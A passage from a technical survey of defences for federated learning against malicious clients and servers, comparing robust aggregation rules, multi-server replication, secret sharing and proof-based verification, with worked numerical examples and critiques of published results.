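Setting f below m can be much worse, because the error then has no limit. If a trimmed mean discards one value at each end and two attackers submit enormous values, one of those values remains in the average. The median avoids this problem because it has no tolerance to set, but it always loses nearly as much accuracy as robustness can cost. In a pool of 25 with no attackers, its worst-case ratio is 12/13.

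Chen, Zhang and Huang tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, against attackers that sent random noise. The table shows the percentage accuracy when the ten classes were split very unevenly among clients and when they were split nearly evenly.

| Tolerance | No attackers, uneven data | No attackers, nearly even data | Four attackers, uneven data | Four attackers, nearly even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
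| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

With nearly even data, a cautious operator should guess high, because setting the tolerance one too low reduces accuracy by 50 points, while setting it three too high reduces it by less than two. With uneven data, guessing high can also reduce accuracy substantially. A tolerance of seven lowers it by 22 points when there are no attackers. The figures for four attackers may not hold against a more careful attack than random noise.

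Splitting clients into pools makes it harder to guess how many malicious clients to tolerate, because the malicious share varies more in small groups. If 10 per cent of clients are malicious, a random pool of 25 must tolerate six (24 per cent) to stay within its limit 99 per cent of the time, while a single server with 75 clients must tolerate fourteen (19 per cent).

### Does robustness prevent learning?

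Raynal and Troncoso (2024) argue in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* that a participant can filter updates reliably only if it has little left to learn from the others. Their argument covers filters that measure an update's distance from a reference, as Krum does, and filters that test a model's behaviour on data, as PoFL's validation contest does. RFC uses both kinds. Raynal and Troncoso did not analyse such combinations but expect them to face the same conflict.

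If a filter accepts any update within a distance δ of its reference, an attacker can push the model by up to δ in each round, and by up to 10δ in ten rounds. A smaller δ slows the attacker, but it also slows honest clients. Raynal and Troncoso demonstrated this on handwritten digits with 20 participants, two of them malicious, and a rule that shrinks distant updates. With δ = 0.5, the attackers made little progress in 50 passes through the training data, but the honest participants learned nothing when there was no attack. With δ = 5, honest participants learned quickly, but the attackers could take almost complete control of the model.

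They also attacked a model for predicting diabetes, with two malicious participants out of ten. Under all three robust rules they tested, the error rate settled at 32 per cent, matching the best result in the study they were reproducing, but every model predicted "no diabetes" for every patient.

Filters that test behaviour can let harmful updates through when they have limited data. A participant with a representative tenth of the digit images accepted 32 per cent of harmful updates under one rule and 37 per cent under another. Here, a harmful update was one that worsened performance on the full data, and all the participants were honest. A deliberate attacker would probably evade the filters more often.

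The experiments are a good reason to distrust claims of complete protection, but the theoretical argument does not fully support its conclusion. For distance filters, the proof assumes a participant that can perfectly separate good updates from bad ones. That participant could search through possible updates until the filter accepted one, and so train a good model alone. Raynal and Troncoso concede that this search is inefficient, and for a network with millions of weights it would be infeasible. Checking a model can also take far less data than training one. With 2,000 random test images, a defender can estimate an accuracy of 90 per cent to within about 1.3 percentage points, but 2,000 images may be far too few to train a comparable model.

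Limiting an attacker's influence also helps, even if some remains. Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, consider the smallest ball that contains all the honest updates. If most clients are honest, their rule returns a point less than √2 times the ball's radius from its centre. The honest average lies inside the ball, so the output is less than about 2.4 radii from that average, whatever the attackers send. This limits the damage in one round, but non-IID data enlarge the ball and weaken the guarantee. The rule also still allows the gradual attack that Raynal and Troncoso describe.

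### Ways to recover accuracy

The simplest remedy for Krum's waste is to average several selected updates, as García-Márquez and colleagues' "Bulyan" does. This reduces random error but assumes that all the selected updates are acceptable. If one of five selected updates is malicious, it contributes a fifth of the average.

In nearest-neighbour mixing, the aggregator replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, counting the update itself, and then applies Krum or another robust rule. With the earlier values of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 9 and a tolerance of one, each of the first four becomes 1.175 and the 9 becomes 3.175. Krum then picks 1.175, the average of the four honest values, instead of 1.1. Chen, Zhang and Huang combine mixing with Krum to construct a rule that comes within a factor of 84 of their bound.

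Mixing does not help the specialist hospital, because the nine zeros remain zeros, the 1 becomes 1/9, and Krum still selects 0. Mixing needs no outside data, but it depends on the same estimate of f and on an honest majority.

#### Learned weights

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the server learns a weight for each client. The server calculates a trial model from the clients' gradients and sends it back to them. The clients return their losses and gradients on that model, and the server adjusts their weights before making the real update. A cap limits the weight of any one client, and only a preset number of clients can have a weight above zero. In an example with ten clients learning handwritten digits, the malicious clients' weights stayed low while the honest clients' weights settled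 at useful levels.

This avoids treating all the accepted clients equally, but the preset number is again a guess about how many are honest. The server also relies on losses that clients report themselves. In the update formula, a lower reported loss raises a client's weight, all else equal, so an attacker has a reason to report a low one. The specialist hospital may get less weight, because a model that handles its patients badly would give it a high loss. Each round needs two exchanges with the clients, although Parsa and colleagues report that faster learning can make up for much of this.

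#### Adjusting the filter during training

A server could instead estimate how strict its filter should be in each round, but attackers contribute to the data behind the estimate. Raynal and Troncoso tested a version in which each participant sets δ from the spread of the updates it receives. Attackers sent updates designed to increase that spread and almost tripled δ, which let them move the model about three times as fast. An adaptive filter therefore needs data that attackers cannot easily influence.

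#### Data held by the server

A small dataset on the server can provide such evidence. In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026), the server uses this dataset to estimate how much each update would reduce the loss, then discards the half that would reduce it least. It takes the geometric median of the remaining updates, limits the size of the result, and then briefly trains the model on the same dataset.

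The server's data were deliberately poor. For the handwritten-character task, it had 900 images made from a computer font. For CIFAR-10, it had 900 photographs from another collection, none of which showed frogs, one of the ten classes. Each round used 20 clients, and the malicious ones either reversed their updates or shifted their labels. The data were split among clients in two ways, and the table gives percentage accuracy for the more uneven split.

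| Images and method | No malicious clients | 30% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, geometric median only | 85.0 | 81.5 | 4.8 |
| Characters, with filter | 84.1 | 67.1 | 2.2 |
| Characters, with filter and server training | 83.5 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-10, geometric median only | 71.4 | 61.4 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, with filter | 67.4 | 52.0 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, with filter and server training | 67.8 | 64.7 | 44.6 |

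The filter alone reduced accuracy when 30 per cent of clients were malicious. Mai and colleagues think it removed honest updates that the geometric median could have used. The full method lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on characters and 3.6 on CIFAR-10 when nobody attacked, but it kept the model useful when most clients were malicious. With 12 attackers among the 20 clients, a perfect filter that discarded ten attackers would leave eight honest clients and two attackers, an honest majority.

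These results also count against a strict reading of Raynal and Troncoso's claim, although Mai and colleagues do not discuss that claim. Training on the server's data alone gave an accuracy of at most about 22 per cent, so the server had much to learn from its clients, yet it could still filter their updates well enough to help. However, the attackers did not adapt to the filter, and Raynal and Troncoso are most concerned with attackers who do.

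The filter also assumes that someone trustworthy can collect relevant data and keep attackers from corrupting it. The data need not closely match the clients' data, but it must at least be good enough to identify harmful updates. Like PoFL's contest, this filter could let through a backdoor that does not affect results on ordinary images, and Mai and colleagues did not test any backdoors.

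## What do several servers guarantee when only some of them lie?

A robust rule is no help if the server ignores its result and publishes some other model. One remedy is to use several servers, in the hope that they are not all malicious. Replication runs the whole aggregation on every server, so that clients can compare the results. Secret sharing splits each update into pieces and gives each server one piece, so that no server can read an update alone. Replication mainly protects the correctness of the model and secret sharing mainly protects privacy, so they need different numbers of honest servers. (Neither number means much if one operator runs all the servers, or if they share a flaw.)

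### Comparing several servers' models

In the simplest form of replication, every client sends its update to every server. Each server returns a model, and each client takes the median of each weight across the models it receives.

Suppose there are five servers. Three are honest and return 0.64, 0.65 and 0.66 for some weight, differing slightly because a few messages arrived late. Two are malicious and return 9. The median of the five values is 0.66, and it stays between 0.64 and 0.66 whatever the malicious servers send. If a third server becomes malicious, the values might be 0.64, 0.65, 9, 9 and 9, and the median is 9 even though the client still receives two honest models. This method therefore needs at least 2f + 1 servers to tolerate f malicious ones.

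A malicious server can also send different models to different clients. If two malicious servers each send 9 to one client and −9 to another, the first client takes 0.66 and the second takes 0.64. Honest clients then start the round from slightly different models.

*Fed-MS*, a 2024 design by Qi, Ma and colleagues, uses a trimmed mean instead of the median. For each weight, a client discards the B highest and B lowest values, where B is the number of malicious servers, and averages the rest. With five servers and B = 2, only the middle value remains, which is the median. But clients have to know B. If they assume one malicious server and there are two, they discard 0.64 and one of the 9s, and the average of the remaining 0.65, 0.66 and 9 is 3.44.

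In a test on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients and ten servers, two of them malicious, accuracy reached 73 to 76 per cent when clients discarded the two highest and two lowest values. It fell to between 8 and 20 per cent under two of the four attacks when clients discarded only one value at each end. One of those two attacks replaced the model with random numbers.

Qi and colleagues also bound the error that the malicious servers cause. With P servers, the bound is proportional to P / (P − 2B)². For ten servers, it is nine times larger with four malicious servers than with two, and it becomes infinite with five. (The paper's threat model allows exactly half the servers to be malicious, but trimming would then leave no values to average.)

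*Fed-MS* saves traffic by having each client send its update to one randomly chosen server, though clients still download a model from every server. The design does not account for malicious clients. Each server takes a plain average of only about five updates, so a single malicious client could spoil an honest server's model by enlarging its update. If two of the ten servers were already malicious, there would then be three bad models, and the trimmed mean can remove only two from either end.

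#### Malicious clients and servers together

Two designs from 2019 handle both. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) presents ByzSGD, in which each server combines the clients' updates with a robust rule and each client takes the median of the servers' models. The rule averages the n − f updates that are closest together.

ByzSGD sets no limit on how long a message may take, which raises the number of servers it needs. A client cannot tell a malicious server that stays silent from an honest one that is slow, so it must be able to proceed after n − f replies. Up to f of those replies may be malicious. For the honest replies to outnumber them, n − 2f must be greater than f, so there must be at least 3f + 1 servers. ByzSGD requires 3f + 2, and the extra server helps keep the honest servers' models close together.

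The servers never agree on one exact model, because that would require repeatedly exchanging files of several hundred megabytes, which would be too slow. They work separately for a number of steps, then exchange models and take medians. Suppose four honest servers have drifted to 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.70, and a fifth, malicious server sends 9. Each honest server takes the median of its own value, the 9 and the first two values to arrive from other honest servers. If the servers at 0.60 and 0.70 both receive 0.62 and 0.64, and the servers at 0.62 and 0.64 both receive 0.60 and 0.70, the four servers' new values are, in order, 0.63, 0.66, 0.67 and 0.67. The largest gap between honest servers has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.04.

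*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) reduces the traffic with a design called LiuBei. The paper's largest network takes up 239 megabytes, so a median over five servers would make every client download about 1.2 gigabytes per round. A LiuBei client normally downloads one model and checks it with two filters. The first compares how quickly the client's gradient changes between models with how quickly it changed in the past. The second checks that the model is close enough to the client's own prediction of it. If the model fails either check, the client asks another server. The servers occasionally exchange models, as in ByzSGD.

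| Method | Servers needed to tolerate f malicious ones | Malicious servers tolerated out of five | Assumption about messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all models | 2f + 1 | 2 | They arrive within a fixed time |
| LiuBei's filters | 3f + 1 | 1 | They arrive within a fixed time |
| ByzSGD | 3f + 2 | 1 | None about delay |

LiuBei needs more servers than the median because malicious servers can influence the record of past values that its first filter relies on.

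In tests without an attack, LiuBei took about 24 per cent longer to converge than ordinary training and lost around 5 per cent in accuracy, which its designers attribute to the robust rule. In other tests, one of four servers was malicious. It reversed its model, replaced it with random numbers, set a tenth of the weights to zero, or multiplied every weight by about 1.035. None of these models passed both filters, and training reached the same accuracy as it did without an attack. Malicious clients did much more damage. When eight of the 20 clients made small, coordinated changes to their updates, accuracy fell from 67 to about 40 per cent.

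ByzSGD took about 32 per cent longer to converge than ordinary training. Its overhead in updates per second ranged from 24 to 220 per cent.

Both designs assume that nobody can add fake servers and, like Krum's proof, that honest clients' data come from the same distribution.

#### What replication leaves exposed

Replication makes privacy worse, since every server in ByzSGD reads every update. The random uploads in *Fed-MS* help little, because if two of ten servers are malicious, a client has about a 1 per cent chance (0.8²⁰) of sending no updates to either over 20 rounds.

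An alternative that uses fewer resources is to let the machines take turns as coordinator. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator* (Argyrou, Bahroun and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network of indoor cameras and adds a rule that uses clients' past behaviour to catch attacks that a single-round filter misses. Rotation removes the fixed server whose failure would stop everything, and it limits how long a malicious coordinator stays in charge. By itself, it does not stop a coordinator from publishing a false model during its turn, and one such round is enough to plant a durable backdoor. If two of ten possible coordinators are malicious and each round picks one at random, the chance of 20 honest rounds in a row is again only 1 per cent.

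Replication's guarantee ends when honest servers are no longer a majority, or earlier in LiuBei and ByzSGD. If one honest server remains, each client that hears from every server still receives one honest model, and might recognise it with good test data of its own. If every server is compromised, clients receive no honest model, and the servers can agree to send any model.

### A layered system that survived too well

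Hierarchical federated learning also uses many servers, but mainly for speed. Regional servers near the clients combine their updates, and a top server combines the regional models. In *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning*, Alqattan, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether this arrangement also withstands attacks. They simulated 100 clients split evenly among 20 regional servers, with a top server that took a plain average in each of 20 rounds. A second version had four more servers between the regional ones and the top.

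Alqattan and colleagues tested up to ten malicious regional servers, which flipped the sign of their models' parameters. The simpler version's error rate rose by at most 0.4 percentage points on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10, the error rate rose by 3 to 4 points in both versions. The researchers assumed that nobody could compromise the top server, so the test covers only malicious servers in the middle of the system.

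Even so, the harm is surprisingly small. If m of 20 regional servers return −w and the rest return roughly w, the average is

((20 − m) · w − m · w) / 20 = (1 − m/10) · w.

With one malicious server, each weight shrinks by a tenth. With five, each weight halves. This may do little harm, because the network can still rank the classes in much the same order. With ten, the models nearly cancel and every weight is close to zero. The network should then do little better than guessing, with an error rate near 90 per cent on ten classes.

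Alqattan and colleagues credit the several levels of averaging, which they say smooth out the effect of outliers. But averaging does not remove outliers, and ten models out of 20 are not outliers. The extra layer also cannot prevent the cancellation, because averaging the averages of equal-sized groups gives the overall average.

The servers may also have flipped their models in only some rounds, or before a further round of honest training. In the simpler version, each regional server aggregates twice before the top server does, so a flip in the first pass would give the clients a chance to repair the damage. Supposing that the servers flipped the changes to the model instead of the model itself would not help, because ten reversed changes would cancel ten honest ones, and the model would stay close to its random starting point unless the attack began late in training.

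The code is public, so other researchers could find out which models the servers flipped and when. For now, the test is weak evidence that layers of servers protect a model. If the top server took a median instead of an average, it could tolerate nine malicious regional servers out of 20 for a well-understood reason, at least when the honest servers' models are similar.

### Splitting updates so that no server can read them

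In additive secret sharing between two servers, a client picks a random number, sends it to server A, and sends server B the true value minus that number. The numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so each piece on its own looks completely random. In the example below, they run from 0 to 99, and 100 counts as 0.

| | True update | Piece for server A | Piece for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
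| Client 1 | 4 | 61 | 43 |
| Client 2 | 7 | 18 | 89 |
| Client 3 | 2 | 85 | 17 |
| Total | 13 | 64 | 49 |

Each server adds up its own pieces. Server A gets 164, which wraps to 64, and server B gets 149, which wraps to 49. These add up to 113, which wraps to 13, the correct total. Server A learns nothing about client 1's update, because it was equally likely to receive 61 whatever the update was.

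One honest server is enough to protect this privacy, but not to ensure that the total is correct. If server B reports 79 instead of 49, the result is 43, and server A cannot tell that it should be 13. If server B reports nothing, server A has only a meaningless 64, and there is no new model. Basic additive sharing therefore guarantees clients a correct model, or any model at all, only if both servers follow the protocol.

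### Why hiding updates makes them hard to filter

The servers in this example learn only that the updates add up to 13. Those updates might be 4, 7 and 2, or 0, 0 and 13, with the 13 coming from an attacker. Krum and the median need to compare individual updates, which secret sharing hides.

*Towards Bidirectional Protection in Federated Learning* (2020) calls secure aggregation and robust filtering contradictory and reconciles them by dividing clients into shards. Secure aggregation hides individual updates within each shard, and the server then applies a robust filter to the shards' combined updates. The design covers malicious clients and a server that is curious but follows the protocol.

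Larger shards hide each update among more clients, but they are more likely to contain an attacker. If 75 clients form 15 random shards of five and 10 per cent of clients are malicious, the chance that at least eight shards are free of attackers is about 76 per cent. A filter that needs a majority of shards to be free of attackers could therefore fail in roughly one round in four. The filter would work far better with one client per shard, but each client's update would no longer be hidden.

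#### Filtering by overlapping groups

*DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) uses two servers and also filters by groups, but it tries to identify the individual attackers. In the basic set-up, each of ten clients sends one copy of its update to each server, with random noise added to one copy and subtracted from the other. Server A forms overlapping groups of three clients and sends server B the sum of its copies for each group. Server B adds its own copies, which cancels the noise, and measures how far each group's average lies from the overall average. A client's score is the sum of these distances for its groups. The servers keep the clients whose scores are closest to the median, and a credit system gradually excludes clients that they repeatedly reject.

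Herath and colleagues developed DSFL after finding a serious leak in an earlier design, LSFL. In LSFL, server B sent server A half of each client's second piece minus the overall average. If one client revealed its second piece to server A, server A could work out the average and then every other client's update.

DSFL does not fully prevent this kind of leak. In the paper's example, one group contains clients 1, 6 and 8, and another contains clients 1, 6 and 9. Server B can calculate both groups' totals and subtract one from the other to get the difference between the updates of clients 8 and 9. If client 8 tells server B its own update, server B can calculate client 9's.

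DSFL offers no protection against a server that changes the totals, because its threat model and security arguments assume that servers follow the protocol and do not collude. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents DSFL as removing LSFL's dependence on this assumption.

Its overhead is small, however. With ten clients, a round took 55.9 milliseconds and 1,088 kilobytes, compared with 22.4 milliseconds and 512 kilobytes for FedAvg. With 20 per cent of clients malicious, its reported accuracy was 97 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 69 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 result is hard to interpret, because FedAvg reached only 55 per cent on the same data with no attackers. A filter should not make an attacked model so much better than an unattacked one, so something other than the defence probably differed between the tests.

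#### Checking the size of a hidden update

ELSA, a two-server protocol from 2023, limits the size of each update and checks that clients obey the limit, without revealing the update. Such a limit would catch the enlarged update of 3.15 in the earlier model-replacement example, but not a harmful update of ordinary size.

*PRoVeFL*, published in 2026, compares ELSA with other designs. It credits ELSA with protecting privacy and limiting malicious clients even when a server is malicious, but not with a way to verify the final aggregate. By that account, one honest server is enough to keep the updates private, but both servers must behave correctly for clients to get the right model.

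#### Filtering numbers that the servers cannot read

*PRoVeFL* supports more demanding filters, including Krum and the trimmed mean. It encrypts the updates instead of splitting them into additive pieces, and divides the decryption key among the servers. All the servers must take part to decrypt anything, so a single honest server can block decryption.

The servers jointly generate a mask, which is a number that none of them knows, and publish it in encrypted form. Each client multiplies its update by this encrypted mask before sending it. The servers then decrypt only the comparisons that the filter needs. Suppose the updates are 4, 7 and 2 and the mask is 13. The servers see masked differences of −39 between clients 1 and 2, 26 between clients 1 and 3, and 65 between clients 2 and 3. This shows that client 1 has the middle value without revealing that the value is 4. A similar method works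 for Krum, because multiplying every distance by the same number does not change which update has the lowest score.

A malicious server might still report a false comparison. Each client therefore publishes a commitment (a kind of fingerprint) to every weight in its update, and others can use these commitments to check the servers' arithmetic. If a check fails, the honest server withholds its part of the decryption and the round stops.

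The privacy of this scheme looks weaker than its security proof suggests. Two malicious clients know the difference between their own updates, so they could help a malicious server find the mask by division. *PRoVeFL* adds small random offsets to prevent this. But the offsets must be small enough to preserve the order of the updates, so the attackers could still get fairly close estimates of the mask and, from it, the other updates.

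The commitments are a more serious problem. For a weight u, the client publishes gᵘ, where g is a public number. The proof relies on it being infeasible to recover u from gᵘ, which is true when u could be any number in a very large range. But a weight stored in 32 bits has only about four billion possible values, and a standard search would find the right one in roughly 130,000 steps. Anyone who sees the commitments could then read the updates, even if every server is honest. Adding a secret random number to each commitment would prevent this, but the checks would also have to change.

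#### What the experiments cost

With 200 clients, a model of 500,000 weights and a simple limit on the size of each weight, a client in *PRoVeFL* needed 0.73 seconds and sent 20 megabytes. The same paper reports 38 seconds and 258 megabytes for ELSA. Each *PRoVeFL* server needed 3.5 seconds and sent 10 megabytes, compared with 31 seconds and 12.8 gigabytes for ELSA.

Better filters require far more traffic between servers. For a model of only 100,000 weights and 100 clients, two servers exchanged 0.26 gigabytes with a filter that compares each update with a trusted reference, 2.3 gigabytes with the trimmed mean and 13 gigabytes with Krum. Krum compares every pair of clients, so doubling the clients to 200 should roughly quadruple its traffic to about 52 gigabytes. The paper reports 26 gigabytes and doesn't explain why the increase is smaller.

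Its estimate of the computation needed for checking also seems too low. It counts one pairing, a slow cryptographic operation, for each weight and treats the total as independent of the number of clients. But the protocol repeats Krum's check for every pair of clients. With 100 clients there are 4,950 pairs, and each of two servers would check 50,000 weights for each pair, or about 250 million pairings per round. At one millisecond each, these would occupy one processor core for nearly three days.

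### One honest server or an honest majority?

A median needs an honest majority, while *PRoVeFL* claims to need only one honest server, because they handle disagreement differently. A median still produces a model when servers disagree, so the result is correct only if it follows the honest servers. A protocol that stops at any disagreement only needs to detect that something is wrong, and one honest server is enough for that. But any malicious server can then halt training at any time. *PRoVeFL* acknowledges that a server that drops updates may leave the clients without a new model.

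The table shows what each design needs for each kind of protection. The privacy entry for *PRoVeFL* assumes that the leaks described above are fixed.

| Design | To keep updates private | To prevent a false model | To deliver a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all models | Not protected | Honest majority | Honest majority |
| DSFL | No collusion, including with clients | Both servers honest | Both servers take part |
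| ELSA | One honest server | Both servers honest | Both servers take part |
| *PRoVeFL* | One honest server | One honest server | All servers take part |

A hospital network might accept an occasional halt to avoid a corrupted diagnostic model. It would know which organisations run its servers and could replace one that kept causing halts. The power to stop every round is a much greater weakness in an open network, where an attacker can easily set up a server.

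If no server is honest, secret sharing protects neither privacy nor correctness. In DSFL and ELSA, the two servers can add their pieces together and read every client's update. In *PRoVeFL*, the servers can read the updates by combining their parts of the key. They can also publish any model they choose, because the checks rely on an honest server refusing to continue. The clients' commitments would still be public, so in principle someone other than a server could use them to check the result. Proofs that need no honest server are based on this idea.

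## Can a false aggregate be detected when every aggregator is malicious?

Clients can often detect a false model even if every aggregator is malicious, provided they publish the right evidence beforehand. *Publicly Auditable MPC-as-a-Service with succinct verification and universal setup* (Kanjalkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls a joint computation publicly auditable when anyone can check the result, even if all the servers that produced it are corrupt. Each client first publishes a commitment, which fixes its input without revealing it. The servers later publish the result with a proof, and anyone can check the proof against the commitments.

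In the first design of this kind, which Baum, Damgård and Orlandi published in 2014, the auditor had to examine the complete record of the computation. Kanjalkar and colleagues reduce what the auditor must check to a proof of about 1.5 kilobytes. In a test with 32 servers and a computation of over a million steps, the servers took about 11 minutes to produce the proof, and an auditor could check it in less than 40 milliseconds.

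The guarantee covers only the computation. If a result appears, the servers applied the stated rule to the committed inputs. Federated learning also requires that the inputs are honest, the updates stay private and the servers deliver a model, and the guarantee covers none of these.

| Property | Can it survive when every aggregator is malicious? |
|---|---|
| Correct computation | Yes, if clients can check the result against commitments that the aggregators cannot change |
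| Honest inputs | Only as far as the clients are honest or the rule limits bad updates |
| Privacy | Only if the aggregators together cannot decrypt or reassemble the updates |
| Delivery of a model | No, because the aggregators can simply stop |

Even correctness can depend on an honest party at an earlier stage. The proofs of Kanjalkar and colleagues use public parameters that people generate from secret random numbers, and anyone who knew all the secrets could forge a proof. Many people can contribute, and only one has to delete their secret to prevent this. That person does not have to run a server or take part in training, so this assumption is easier to satisfy than assuming that one server is honest.

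### Checking a sum against commitments

Suppose three clients commit to the updates 2, 5 and −1. A common method, the Pedersen commitment, hides an update w with a random number s by publishing

C = gʷ · hˢ,

where g and h are public. If the random numbers are 4, 1 and 3, the clients publish g²h⁴, g⁵h¹ and g⁻¹h³. Multiplying the three adds up the exponents and gives g⁶h⁸, although an observer sees only the resulting number and not the 6 or the 8.

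The aggregator has received the updates and the random numbers, so it can announce the totals 6 and 8, and anyone can check that they reproduce the product. If it announces 9 instead of 6, the check fails unless it also changes the second number to compensate for the extra 3. Finding that number is infeasible as long as nobody knows how g and h are related. An aggregator that had secretly chosen h = g³ could announce 9 and 7, because 9 + 3 × 7 and 6 + 3 × 8 are both 30. Designers therefore generate g and h by a public procedure that nobody can manipulate.

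#### Leaving clients out and adding them

A malicious aggregator could also leave out the third client and announce a sum of 7. If it presents only the first two clients' commitments, the check passes because 2 + 5 = 7. The check is useful only if everyone knows which commitments it should include.

Lesaignoux and colleagues fix the list of commitments with a bulletin board, a public record that participants can add to but nobody can delete from. Each client signs and posts its own commitments. After a deadline, all validly signed entries count, and a verifier rejects any proof that omits one. If a client instead sends its commitment only to the aggregator, the aggregator can claim it never received anything. Since phones often drop out of training, the other clients cannot tell whether this is true.

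A fixed list also gives malicious clients a way to stop training. A client could post its commitments but never send the corresponding update, and then even an honest aggregator could not complete a proof for the full list. No one could tell from the board alone whether the client or the aggregator was at fault. Requiring clients to post encrypted updates to the board would help settle such disputes, but it would make the record much larger.

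Even with a fixed list, an aggregator can collude with a client on that list. Suppose the aggregator controls a fourth registered client and receives the updates 2, 5 and −1 before the deadline. It can make the sum 9 by having the fourth client commit to 3, and every check will pass. Requiring all clients to commit before anyone sends an update would prevent the aggregator from tuning the last value exactly, but model replacement works late in training without exact knowledge of the other updates. A proof of correct averaging therefore limits a malicious aggregator to what a malicious client could do, but under FedAvg one client can overwrite the whole model.

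#### Different records for different clients

Clients can all check their records correctly and still end up with different models. The aggregator might show the first two clients a list of only their two commitments and a sum of 7, and show the third client the full list and a sum of 6. Each client finds its own commitment on the list it receives, and the sum matches that list.

*Aion* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) prevents aggregators from issuing conflicting models by requiring several of them to sign each model. With n aggregators, of which up to f are malicious, a valid model needs signatures from at least n − f of them. If there are four aggregators and one is malicious, three must sign. Any two groups of three share at least two members, so at least one honest aggregator would have to sign both conflicting models, and it would refuse. If all four are malicious, they can sign any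 number of conflicting models.

The common record therefore has to be outside the aggregators' control. *Federated learning with differential privacy and an untrusted aggregator* (Liu, 2023) assumes that a public blockchain, or even a free web service such as Wikipedia, could serve as the bulletin board.

#### Dividing the work among many clients

In Liu's Aero system, phones share the work of checking a sum. The server must publish its additions as a tree. For the updates 2, 5, −1 and 4, it publishes the partial sums 7 and 3 and the total 10. If it publishes a total of 13 instead, at least one of the three additions must be wrong, and a phone can find the error by checking that addition alone.

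Summing 10,000 updates takes 9,999 additions. If 100,000 honest phones each check one at random, the chance that they all miss a single false addition is about 1 in 22,000. One test setting had a billion phones, 10,000 of which contributed to each round. To train a model with 1.2 million weights, an ordinary phone needed 15 milliseconds of processor time and about 3 kilobytes of traffic per round, while a phone that contributed an update needed about 13 minutes and 234 megabytes.

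Aero also keeps the updates private from the server, because randomly chosen groups of phones hold the decryption keys. This moves some trust to the clients, and the design assumes that only a small fraction of them are malicious. It also assumes that the server is malicious only occasionally, for example when a rogue employee interferes. Aero checks only additions, so it does not support a rule such as Krum.

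### Zero-knowledge proofs of an average

In *zkFL* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the aggregator must prove that it added up the updates correctly. The proof must show that each commitment contains the update the aggregator used for that client, that the published total is the sum of those updates, and that each client signed its commitment. If the proof fails, the clients halt training.

The steps that Wang and colleagues list leave a gap at the end. The aggregator sends the clients the summed update, a commitment to it and the proof. The proof covers only the commitment, and the clients do not receive the random number they need to check that the commitment matches the sum they were sent. A malicious aggregator could therefore prove the honest sum of 6 but send 9. Requiring the aggregator to also send the total of the random numbers, which is 8 in the example, would easily close the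 gap.

Once clients have that total, however, the zero-knowledge proof seems to add little, because they can multiply the commitments and check the sum themselves, and anyone can check the signatures. Such proofs are more useful when the aggregation rule has steps that should stay hidden, such as rejecting suspicious updates.

They are also slow. For an image network with 23.5 million weights, the aggregator needed about 55 minutes to produce the proof, and checking it took roughly half as long. For a network about half that size, computing the commitments took each client another 10 to 20 minutes. Over the 500 or more rounds that training with phones needs, the proofs alone would add at least 19 days for the larger network. Wang and colleagues put the traffic at about 1.5 gigabytes per client per round, which takes 12 seconds to transfer at one gigabit per second but ten minutes at 20 megabits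 per second. They conclude that zkFL does not heavily compromise training speed. That may be true for a few hospitals that train one model over several months, but probably not for phones.

*ByzSFL* (2025) offers part of the explanation. It points out that proof systems use whole numbers while neural networks use decimals, so designers have to convert every weight. It also notes that earlier proofs in federated learning covered only small statements, such as that a value lies within a given range.

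Later designs try to reduce the computing resources that the proof requires. *zkFL-Health* (2025) splits the proof into small steps and combines them one after another, so that the aggregator needs less memory for models with more than eight million parameters. It can prove a weighted average, as FedAvg requires. Such a proof shows that the aggregator used the stated weights, but not that a hospital claiming 600 patient records really has them.

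*Secure UAV-assisted Federated Learning* (2025) reports a much shorter time, averaging 1.46 milliseconds for a model with 230,000 weights. At zkFL's speed, a model of this size would take about 32 seconds. The reported time is about 6 nanoseconds per weight, which is hardly enough for any cryptographic work on each one, so the proof probably covers a much smaller statement than the sum of all the updates.

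### Proving a robust rule

Requiring the aggregator to prove that it applied a robust rule makes it harder for a colluding client to overwrite the model. But robust rules depend on comparisons, and proving a comparison without revealing the numbers takes a lot of computation, because the proof must follow the same steps whatever the data are. To prove that a value is the median of 100 updates, an aggregator has to show on which side of it each update lies. For a model with a million weights, that means 100 million hidden comparisons. Krum avoids comparing individual weights, but the proof would have to cover the distance between every pair of clients and the sorting of those distances.

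Lesaignoux and colleagues chose a rule that needs far fewer comparisons. They scale all updates to the same length, add them up, and accept an update only if it points in nearly the same direction as the sum. They measure this by the cosine of the angle between the update and the sum, which is 1 if their directions are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. With 100 clients, this takes 100 comparisons.

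Suppose a model has two weights and three clients submit the updates (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0), each of length 1. Their sum is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, and the cosines between the updates and the sum are 0.8, 1 and −0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the rule accepts the first two updates and rejects the third. The proof compares squares to avoid square roots, so the first update passes because 0.64 is more than 0.49. The third cosine also squares to 0.64, so the proof must separately show that the cosine is not negative. The aggregator then commits to a 1 for each accepted update and a 0 for each rejected one, multiplies each update by its number, and proves that the published model, (0.9, 0.3), is the average of the accepted updates.

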